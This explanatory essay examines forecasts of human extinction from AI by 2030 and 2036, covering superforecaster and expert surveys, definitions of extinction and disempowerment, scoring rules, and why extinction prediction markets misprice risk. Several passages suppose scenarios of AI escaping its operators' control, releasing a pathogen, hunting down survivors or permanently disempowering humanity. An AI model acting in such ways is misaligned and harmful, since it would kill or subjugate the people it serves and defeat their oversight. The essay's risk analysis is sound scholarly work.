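# Near-Term Probabilities of Human Extinction from AI: How They Are Elicited and What Counts as Extinction

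## What does a probability of extinction by 2030 mean?

Near-term extinction probabilities are estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity by a date no more than about ten years away. Researchers collect them through forecasting tournaments, surveys, prediction markets and bets, and some people announce their own in interviews or on social media. These estimates vary widely.

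In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs prediction tournaments, asked 88 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Their median answer for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, as Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his statement in full. Hubinger's figure is more than 100,000 times the superforecasters' median for 2030.

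Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, and some from the superforecasters and Hubinger answering different questions. Nobody can tell how much comes from the different questions until both are written out.

### The four parts of a forecast

A probability of extinction needs a specified event, cause, deadline and condition. If one is missing, readers will fill it in, usually in different ways.

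| | Median superforecaster, 2022 | Hubinger, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI kills "all humans" |
| Cause | AI | AI |
| Deadline | 2030 | About September 2036 |
| Condition | None | None stated |

The tournament's event is slightly broader than the other, since a world with 3,000 survivors would count. This difference alone should make the superforecasters' probability higher.

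The cause looks the same in both columns, but "AI" can cover more than one kind of cause. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad worries among experts: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. A forecaster has to decide whether to count a plague that terrorists made with an AI system's help. Hubinger does not settle this in the post, but goes on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (roughly, making an AI far more capable than people act as people intend). That suggests loss of control is the main concern.

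Deadlines cause the most confusion. The superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their figure covers a little over eight years. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and more than half of it falls after 2030. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) uses 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the words "within the next decade" correctly and a few lines later reports them as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The mistake is easy to make because Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, had written "by the end of the decade".

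A condition is an "if" attached to the forecast, most often "if superhuman AI is built". Take someone who gives a 20% chance to superintelligence arriving within ten years, and a 50% chance to everyone dying if it does. Ignoring other routes to extinction, that person's unconditional figure is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Quote the 50% without its "if" and the same opinion sounds five times as grim. Real forecasts move in this way too. In a follow-up survey, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% once they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI able to stand in for human labour across the board, had arrived by 2070. (The follow-up gave no definition of extinction, so the comparison is a little loose.)

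Hubinger stated the 10% without conditions, so it is most naturally read as already allowing for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time. The estimate is a personal view, not Anthropic's. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Hubinger later called the risk from today's models low.

### A number for a belief

Neither figure comes from counting past cases. An actuary can estimate the risk of dying in a plane crash from a century of flights, but AI has never driven a species like ours extinct, so there is no comparable record. Shendruk calls such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's post, arguing that the 10% rests on prior belief and judgment, with no data or model behind it, and that the public will mistake it for an expert measurement.

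Gold is right that this number measures how confident a particular person is that something will happen. Philosophers call it a degree of belief, or a subjective probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that epistemology and cognitive science routinely model people's opinions this way. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* illustrates the idea with betting odds on a sports match. If you think a team has a 20% chance of winning, then odds of 4 to 1 against it are fair, because you lose $1 if it loses and gain $4 if it wins. You can hold that view even if the two teams have never met. The analogy works less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

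The number can still be meaningful. The objection applies equally to the one in a million, which has no observed cases behind it either, so a critic who rejects 10% for lack of data cannot then treat a tiny figure as the default. Disagreement is also easier to see in numbers than in words. The same explainer points out that "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. Anyone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 cannot give 12% to extinction by 2030, since extinction by 2030 is also extinction by 2036.

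In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King 2024), Isaac King, a writer on forecasting and AI risk, complains that critics who reject these numbers accept looser probabilities about everyday matters without objection. A reader replied under the post that forecasts about sport or markets have some base rate behind them and a penalty for overconfidence, whereas people who predict doom don't expect to be around if they turn out right. This reply concerns how anyone could check the number and doesn't address what the number means.

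### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters are usually checked for calibration, meaning that about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. If people are still here in September 2036, Hubinger will have been no more wrong than a weather forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain on a day that stayed dry. Survival would be very weak evidence for a lower figure. Someone who had put the risk for that decade at one in a million would have been almost certain of survival, and someone at 10% would have been 90% sure, so survival would favour the lower figure by a factor of about 1.1. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, demanded in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that claims like these be open to disproof, but survival to the deadline cannot disprove a 10% forecast.

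So people look to a forecaster's record on other questions. Superforecasters have a good record, mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. Hadshar concedes that evidence is limited that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI or to unprecedented events.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning achieves this, but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecasting researchers therefore also use scores that reward giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. The best known is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no event, it is a penalty of (Y − q)², where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

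The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance gets the best expected score by stating 10%. Raftery (2004) gives the strict version, under which any other answer does worse on average.

- Stating 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.
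- Playing it down to 1% raises the penalty to about 0.098.
- Exaggerating to 30% raises it to 0.13.

Some plausible-looking rules reward dishonest forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, also lists a penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and Y. Under that rule, our forecaster expects to lose 0.18 by honestly saying 10% but only 0.10 by saying zero, so people do better by rounding small risks down to zero.

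The Brier score normally gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe, but not when the event is extinction. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if people survive, and the penalty is then q², where q is the reported probability. This is smallest when q is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would report zero whatever they believed.

### Group figures and ten-year figures

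The one-in-a-million figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few high answers can raise it a lot. In a comment exchange under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the 2022 tournament's short name), one of the researchers confirmed that the superforecasters' answers for 2030 had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.6 percentage points, which is far larger than the median of 0.0001%. For example, one person answering 24% and 87 answering practically zero would produce about that spread. The mean would then be about 0.3%, thousands of times the median. Both would be correct summaries of the same group, so a statement of what "superforecasters think" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the figure is a median or a mean.

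A cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at any point up to a stated date. A hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If Hubinger's 10% over ten years is spread evenly, the hazard is about 1% a year, and the cumulative probability by the end of 2030 is roughly 4.4%. Shendruk's paraphrase puts the whole 10% in that shorter period, which raises the yearly hazard to about 2.4%. Hubinger gave no breakdown by year, and the risk may not be even. If it depends on systems that nobody has built yet, most of it could fall late in the ten years.

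### Why short horizons attract attention

People ask about near-term probabilities partly because they bear on choices being made now. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an esoteric argument becoming a question for lawmakers and investors within days. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators. A risk that falls within ten years is harder to leave to a later Congress than one spread over a century. Researchers also single out the decade because AI may start to speed up the building of better AI, so the most dangerous systems could arrive sooner than past progress would suggest.

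According to the same Axios article, a 10% chance of disaster can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with boarding a new aircraft that has a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would do.

The other attraction of near-term extinction forecasts is that their deadlines will arrive soon, which may affect what people are willing to say. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They read this as consistent with people arguing more freely for their side when an embarrassing result is further off. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely expected dangerous AI to arrive later, and the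 forecasts alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### Where "p(doom)" came from

Much of the public argument about extinction from AI uses the term p(doom), which borrows the mathematical notation for a probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. It remained a half-joking shorthand among insiders until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, dislikes the term. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares it to the made-up dates for advanced AI that people used to swap at parties. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

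The term began in conversation, and nobody had to resolve it as a forecasting question, which probably explains why it so often comes without a date or a definition. King lists several things people mean by it: AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence, or shortly after superintelligence. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. Another reader of King's post added that people rarely state what they assume governments will do when they give a number, although strict regulation might lower it a good deal.

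"Doom" is just as ambiguous. Many people include disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of King's post gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%, so they wrongly conclude that they disagree about AI.

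Published lists of p(doom) figures repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists a figure of 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

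## What counts as wiping out humanity?

To compare Amodei's 25% with Hubinger's 10%, we need to know how bad an outcome must be to count as going "really, really badly". People who forecast AI disasters use at least six thresholds, ranging from the death of every human to a financial loss smaller than a single hurricane has caused.

### The definitions in use

Literal extinction means that no living member of the human species remains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use this strict biological definition and note that even a catastrophe killing billions would not meet it. For other species, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) requires that "there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", according to the Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories*. Biologists presume a species extinct when exhaustive surveys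 across its historic range, at suitable times of day and year, find no individuals. People could not use this test to confirm human extinction, because someone would have to be alive to do the survey.

Forecasting questions often use a near-extinction threshold instead, usually fewer than 5,000 people alive. XPT, a 2022 tournament, used this definition of extinction.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts repeatedly sends to researchers who publish at leading AI venues, asks about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question. The 2023 survey asked about the next 100 years, according to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*. Respondents must decide for themselves which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction.

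Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one of his three main types, according to the EA Forum's *Human extinction* entry. The other two are a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia from which they never escape.

XPT also had a question about catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. With a little over eight billion people alive today, that is more than 800 million deaths. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

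Others use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people (about 0.01% of humanity) or cost more than $100 billion. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) considered events that directly kill more than a million people in one year.

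### Which probabilities must be larger

If every case of one outcome is also a case of another, the second must be at least as probable. For the same cause and the same deadline, this puts several of the definitions in order:

- P(literal extinction) ≤ P(fewer than 5,000 alive) ≤ P(more than 10% dead within five years) ≤ P(more than a million dead)
- P(literal extinction) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment)
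- P(literal extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)

The last line assumes that nothing else could carry on humanity's potential after the last human died, an assumption that some philosophers reject.

A catastrophe can meet a death threshold without disempowering anyone, and vice versa. A plague that kills 15% of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild, is a catastrophe at the 10% threshold but disempowers nobody. An AI that takes permanent control of a healthy population disempowers everyone without killing anyone. So a person can consistently give 2% to a catastrophe at the 10% threshold and 30% to disempowerment, or the other way round.

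The same reasoning limits a combined figure. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as overlapping endpoints, and define their overall existential event as at least one of them occurring. If someone gives 2% to extinction, 1% to irreversible collapse and 6% to disempowerment, their figure for the overall event must lie between 6% and 9%. It is 6% if the two smaller risks occur only alongside disempowerment, and 9% if no two of the three ever occur together.

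There is one exception to the first line of the ordering. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) points out that humanity could die out without a disaster or a universal decision to stop having children, if birth rates stayed below replacement level for long enough. If people lived to about 80 and the population shrank by 1% a year, roughly 9% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period would die by its end, almost all of old age. After about 1,400 years, fewer than 5,000 people would remain. The population would have passed the near-extinction threshold without ever meeting the 10% one.

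If AI companions put people off having children until humanity died out, AI would have caused an extinction without causing a catastrophe, at least by Astral Codex Ten's description of XPT. It describes a catastrophe as an event that kills people, and old age isn't such an event. Going by headcount alone, the very end of the decline would count as a catastrophe, because everyone alive five years before the last death would be dead once it occurred.

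This exception can't matter over a short horizon. The population can fall from eight billion to zero in ten years only if nearly everyone dies early. Anyone who assigns a 10% probability to literal extinction by 2036 must therefore assign at least 10% to each of the death thresholds by 2036.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about a world where everybody is dead and a world where everybody is fine. In between they often disagree.

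| Case | Literal extinction | Fewer than 5,000 alive | Extinction or disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | More than 10% dead in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plague spares 3,000 islanders, whose descendants rebuild | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A plague spares 50 people, too few to recover | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills most people and keeps a million in permanent captivity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
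| Over a century, everyone chooses to become a digital mind | Yes | Depends on who counts as a person | Depends on who counts as human | Depends on who counts as human | No |
| At the deadline, half of humanity has just died and nothing can save the rest | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

Literal extinction is hard to bring about mainly because people in remote places can survive. Astral Codex Ten says that people in bunkers or on remote islands would live through a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter after it, and that even the worst pandemic might miss an uncontacted Amazonian tribe. It suggests that XPT's participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any cause because an AI could deliberately hunt survivors down. If that is right, the choice between the literal definition and the 5,000 floor matters less for AI than for plague or war, because an AI that had deliberately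 cut humanity to a few thousand could probably kill the rest.

A population too small to recover is a harder case. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse. In a collapse, societies lose much of their industry, technology and organisation, but large numbers of people may survive and rebuild. Loss of viability means the survivors can no longer sustain their numbers by reproducing. Extinction is complete only when the last person has died. Biologists similarly call a species functionally extinct while a few individuals are still alive. Concluding that loss of viability will end in extinction requires further assumptions about biology and the survivors' technology. For example, a group of fifty people that might otherwise die out could last if it had a working fertility clinic and a store of frozen embryos.

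The 5,000 floor is a poor measure of viability. According to Torres, the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. If the minimum is 150, then 4,000 healthy survivors could recover, but a question with the 5,000 floor would count them as extinct. The same question would count 10,000 survivors as safe, even though they would die out if the minimum is 40,000.

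In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species has survived, but she suspects most of us would ask what the point was. Her argument also covers cases where many people survive but lose what makes them distinctive, perhaps because a virus has destroyed their ability to reason or dependence on technology has eroded their intelligence. Humanity has then survived if the word means the species, but not if it means what people are able to do. Population counts and death tolls would not show this loss.

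The IUCN lists a species as "Extinct in the Wild" when its only known survivors are in captivity, in cultivation or in naturalised populations well outside their past range. A similar category could cover people whom an AI keeps alive, but no forecaster seems to use one. Whether such an outcome counts as near-extinction therefore depends on how many people the AI keeps. Keeping 4,000 captives would meet the threshold but keeping 6,000 would not, even if the captives' lives were identical.

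For a short horizon, the most important case is extinction that is under way when the deadline passes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a point after which an AI system is in use and people can no longer prevent their own extinction. That point could come years before the last death. If it comes in 2029 and the last person dies in 2034, a question about literal extinction by 2030 resolves as no, even though nothing after 2029 could have prevented extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise do not count a low chance of survival as extinction. Someone who expects AI to take control in 2029 and kill people slowly could consistently give a tiny probability of extinction by 2030 and a large one by 2040. A reader who saw only the 2030 figure would wrongly conclude that this person thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction.

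### Digital minds and other successors

Another disagreement is about who has to disappear. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

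If people gradually turned themselves into a new species, or uploaded their minds to computers and let their bodies die, that would be terminal but not final extinction. An AI that killed everyone and spent the rest of time making paperclips would also cause terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would have succeeded us. It would also be normative extinction on the view that paperclip production is no substitute for human lives.

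Torres, a critic of the futurist movements behind much of the worry about AI, argues that many people in these movements care only about final and normative extinction. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) uses the same distinction to warn that two people can both say they oppose human extinction yet want opposite futures. One may want to preserve our species, while the other would be happy for something better to replace it.

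The standard definitions of existential risk are ambiguous about whether human extinction counts if digital minds replace humans. Nick Bostrom, whose work Ord builds on, defines existential risk partly as the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that the review *Extinction of the human species* repeats. A civilisation of digital minds would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they acknowledge that anyone who allows for successors would have to revise the classification.

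I would not expect Torres's distinctions to change a forecast for 2030 or 2036 much. Hubinger wrote about AI killing "all humans", which is terminal extinction whatever one thinks of successors. The definitions differ on cases where people willingly leave their biology behind, and all eight billion seem unlikely to do so within ten years. Over a century, the choice of definition could change the forecast a lot. Critch and Krueger similarly allow for extinction that people could have prevented at every step but never did, and suggest that readers may sometimes need to take "human extinction" as short for "involuntary human extinction".

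### What "caused by AI" covers

The cause needs a definition as much as the outcome does. Everyone could die because an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and releases a pathogen, because a terrorist group uses an AI system to design the same pathogen, or because two governments fight a nuclear war after an AI warning system falsely reports an attack. Forecasters may count all three as caused by AI, or only the first.

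Actual questions differ a good deal:

- The question behind Manifold's *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* uses the word "cause" with no further definition. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money, and each trader is free to include or leave out the terrorists and the war.
- Manifold's *will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* is much narrower. The AI's actions must be ones that its operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted, and incidents where they knew of the risk and ignored it do not count.
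- For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its repeated survey begun in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one about more than 10% of the world's population dying from any source, and another about a catastrophe on that scale "directly caused by AI".
- Samotsvety let one event count under several causes. If somebody used a biological weapon invented by AI during a third world war, it would count as an AI disaster, a biological weapons disaster and a world war.

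Hubinger has warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. If a system from a company whose staff had given such warnings killed a million people, a trader could argue that the deaths did not count under the rogue AI wording because the operators had known of the risk. The wording seems to suit an unforeseen accident better than the disaster that AI researchers worry about most.

LEAP's pair of questions is more useful. A nuclear war that AI helped to start might not count in the question that says "directly", but it would certainly count in the question about any source. A forecaster who thinks AI will mostly kill people by making their wars worse can therefore give a low answer to the first question and a higher answer to the second. However, the second answer also includes disasters unrelated to AI, so the gap between the two is only an upper limit on AI's indirect share.

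Saeri and colleagues divided the harms in yet another way. They put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or accident under "dangerous capabilities". They acknowledged that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when an AI acts alone. Critch and Krueger ask whether a system that builds a second system has brought about whatever the second one does, and they leave the question open. The question is more practical now than it was in 2020 because more AI systems do AI research.

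### What a low threshold does to the number

Saeri and colleagues ran their study in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

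Assuming no new safeguards against AI, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. When they assumed practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These numbers don't contradict the superforecasters' one in a million for extinction by 2030, because the experts were giving probabilities for a very different event. Their threshold of a million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the deaths needed to reach 10% of humanity. Their financial threshold was $100 billion, less than the roughly $125 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. Civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy or democratic norms also counted, even if nobody died. The five risks that stayed above a 10% probability included environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. I find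 it easier to picture either of those costing $100 billion by 2030 than killing a million people.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this scale. Experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind for the same risk, and the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong at the level with more than 100 million deaths instead of the level with one million. They chose 10% only as a reference line for comparing the risks, and small changes to the scale could move some risks across that line. The 18 figures can't simply be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

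The other widely used figure for a million deaths is a ten-year estimate of 10% for AI. It is often attributed to Sentinel, a group that watches for emerging global catastrophes, but it comes from an October 2024 Samotsvety post that discusses what the group's estimates mean for Sentinel's work. Seven Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance of AI directly killing more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They counted four natural pandemics in the last hundred years that were big enough to serve as precedents for the same threshold, and they gave another one a 22% chance.

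The 10% combines six widely spread answers for AI, listed as 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety converted each probability into odds and took the geometric mean (multiplying the six odds together and taking the sixth root), which corresponds to a probability of 9.7%. The ordinary average of the same answers is about 17%, and the median is 13%.

An estimate can depend on which deaths the forecaster attributes to AI. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence arriving within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it did, and a 20% chance if it did not. The combined probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, which matches the highest answer on the list. For the 70% figure, the forecaster explicitly assumed that wars fought with AI would count. The writer of another comment on the AI question was unsure whether to include wars caused by AI. Different readings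 of the question could therefore explain some of the gap between 1% and 40%, though nobody can tell how much.

An estimate for a lower death toll puts an upper limit on the probability of extinction, because if AI kills everyone within ten years, it must kill more than a million people in at least one of those years. The difference in definitions therefore can't explain why Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the death of everyone is higher than Samotsvety's 10% for a million deaths, though the two years between the estimates might. The 10% doesn't set a lower limit, so someone could accept it and still think extinction practically impossible.

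### Broad and narrow definitions

Which threshold matters most depends partly on why extinction would be bad. Torres describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills 100%. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future generations from existing.

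Parfit's view gives a reason to ask specifically about extinction, and about any collapse that would end humanity's future just as surely. Torres rejects that view and holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that dying out involves. If Torres is right, the death of the last 5,000 people is no worse than the death of any other 5,000, and a threshold based on the number of deaths captures most of what matters.

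The argument for broad definitions is that humanity could lose everything without going extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki describe large, healthy and even prosperous populations that have permanently lost any say in where civilisation is going. A forecaster who answers only about literal extinction must exclude such a world, along with the million people in captivity. Finneron-Burns makes the same point about tiny remnants, doubting that anyone working to reduce existential risk would be comforted to hear that "a few happy people survived".

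Critch and Krueger defend a narrower focus. They built their research agenda around extinction rather than wider global catastrophes because the survival of the species is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. People can agree on whether a society is alive even when they disagree about whether it is disempowered.

Narrow definitions are also easier to check, at least if people survive. Anyone alive on 1 January 2031 will know that literal extinction did not happen by 2030, but they may not be able to tell whether humanity has been permanently disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, and that deciding which forms of influence matter involves value judgements. In 2031 one person could believe that humanity had already lost control for good while another saw only a heavy reliance on useful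 software, and counting people or deaths would not settle the disagreement. Questions about a million deaths or the death of 10% of humanity are the ones that could be answered yes or no with plenty of people left to score them, but they are also the furthest from extinction.

Combining extinction and disempowerment, as ESPAI does, captures more of what people fear but makes the answer harder to interpret. A reply of 5% could come from someone who gives 4.9% to extinction and almost nothing to disempowerment, or from someone who does the reverse. Researchers could tell these two people apart by adding a question about extinction alone.

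## What does the price in an extinction market measure?

Prediction markets have questions about extinction alone. On Manifold, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?" stood at 5% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a page that tracks the site. Treated as a probability, that price is 50,000 times the superforecasters' median for 2030. But no trader would be alive to collect on a bet that extinction happens, so the usual reason for treating a price as a probability doesn't apply.

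### How trades become a price

In a yes-or-no market, each YES share pays 100 cents if the event happens, and each NO share pays 100 cents if it doesn't, so if YES costs 30 cents, NO costs about 70. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the standard reading, in which a YES price of X cents implies an X% chance that the event happens.

Suppose a YES share costs 50 cents and you think the event has a 60% chance. The share is worth 60 cents to you on average, so you expect to gain 10 cents on each one you buy. Your buying pushes the price up, and people who think it is too high buy NO and push it back down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare thinks it is wrong enough to be worth trading on.

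Manifold works this way with a play currency called mana. According to its FAQ, users start with 1,000 mana and can't convert it to cash.

Even an ordinary price is only roughly a probability, because a bet ties up money. *No, the Polymarket price does not mean we can immediately* discusses a bird flu market on Polymarket, where people trade with real money. YES cost 16 cents, and someone had argued that anybody unwilling to bet against it must accept at least a 16% chance of the event. It replies that buying NO is like making a loan, since it turns $0.84 now into $1 in August at the earliest. A person could think the chance was far below 16% and still have better uses for the money.

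### The payoff problem

A market can't reward a correct prediction if the predicted outcome prevents the payout, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* points out. A YES share on extinction would pay out only after everyone had died, so holding one until then is worth nothing to a self-interested trader, even one who is sure that extinction is coming.

Traders on the other side of the market face a different problem. Let π be the price of YES as a fraction of the payout, p the trader's own probability of extinction, T the number of years to the deadline, and r the yearly return on money invested elsewhere.

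- A NO share costs 1 − π and pays 1 if humanity survives, so its expected payoff is 1 − p.
- The same money invested elsewhere grows to (1 − π)(1 + r)^T. It is also worthless after extinction, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 − π)(1 + r)^T.

NO is the better buy if 1 − p > (1 − p)(1 − π)(1 + r)^T. The factor 1 − p appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

π > 1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

With r at 4% and four years to go, NO is worth buying only if YES costs more than about 14.5 cents. With one year to go, the threshold is about 3.8 cents. These thresholds don't depend on the trader's opinion about AI, so they are the same for someone who shares Hubinger's 10% estimate and someone who shares the superforecasters' one in a million.

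If YES trades at 10 cents with four years left, a sceptic who thinks the risk is practically zero could buy NO for 90 cents and collect 100. But the same 90 cents invested at 4% a year would grow to about 105, so the sceptic has no financial reason to correct the price, even if it seems far too high.

An ordinary market also has a range of prices at which nobody has a reason to trade, but that range depends on what traders believe. Suppose they all give a 10% chance to some event that they would all survive. At the same 4% a year over four years, they will buy YES below about 8.5 cents and NO when YES costs more than about 23 cents, and any price in between can persist. If they all change their estimate to 50%, the range becomes roughly 43–57 cents. In an extinction market the range stays at 0–14.5 cents whatever traders believe, which is the range an ordinary market would have if every trader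 thought the event impossible.

The derivation assumes that people save their money until the deadline. Someone who expects the world to end soon may prefer to spend it now, which makes NO even less attractive to them.

The line also falls as the deadline approaches, reaching about 0.3 cents in the last month. Self-interested traders will therefore push the price of YES towards zero near the end, even if they are becoming more worried. If the 2030 market drops during 2029, that alone won't be evidence that the danger has passed.

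*Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that the main problem is people's irrationality about such risks, which a market can do little to discipline. It considers collecting winnings a lesser problem because many disasters would leave survivors, and perhaps working markets. That is a fair point about nuclear war, but a market on literal extinction fails to impose discipline even if every trader is rational.

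Replacing literal extinction with a near-extinction threshold doesn't help much, because Manifold is unlikely to be working if only 4,000 people survive. Even in a market on a smaller disaster, bets can pay out only if the site survives. According to a comment apparently by Yudkowsky under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, AI kills everyone in most of the cases where it kills that many people. YES bettors are therefore betting on the narrower possibility that AI kills half a billion people without disrupting the site's payouts.

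### The prices on Manifold

Manifold has several markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before a given year. The figures for 2100 come from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

| | Before 2030 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| YES price, June 2026 | 5% | 14% |
| Traders | 1,105 | 814 |
| Trading volume | 7.3 million mana | 4.2 million mana |
| Years to deadline | About 3.5 | About 73.5 |
| Price above which NO beats a 4% return | 12.8% | 94% |
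| Yearly return from buying NO and waiting | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Both prices are well below the level at which buying NO would return 4% a year. Traders who can earn 4% elsewhere have no financial reason to correct the 2030 price until about September 2028, when that level will have fallen to the market's price of 5%. Buying NO on the 2100 market returns only about 0.2% a year, and most of its traders will die before it pays out.

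The 4% is only an illustration, since mana can't be deposited in a bank. A trader's alternative to an extinction market is usually another Manifold market. A skilled trader who can make 20% a year in other markets shouldn't buy NO on the 2030 market unless the price of YES is above 47%.

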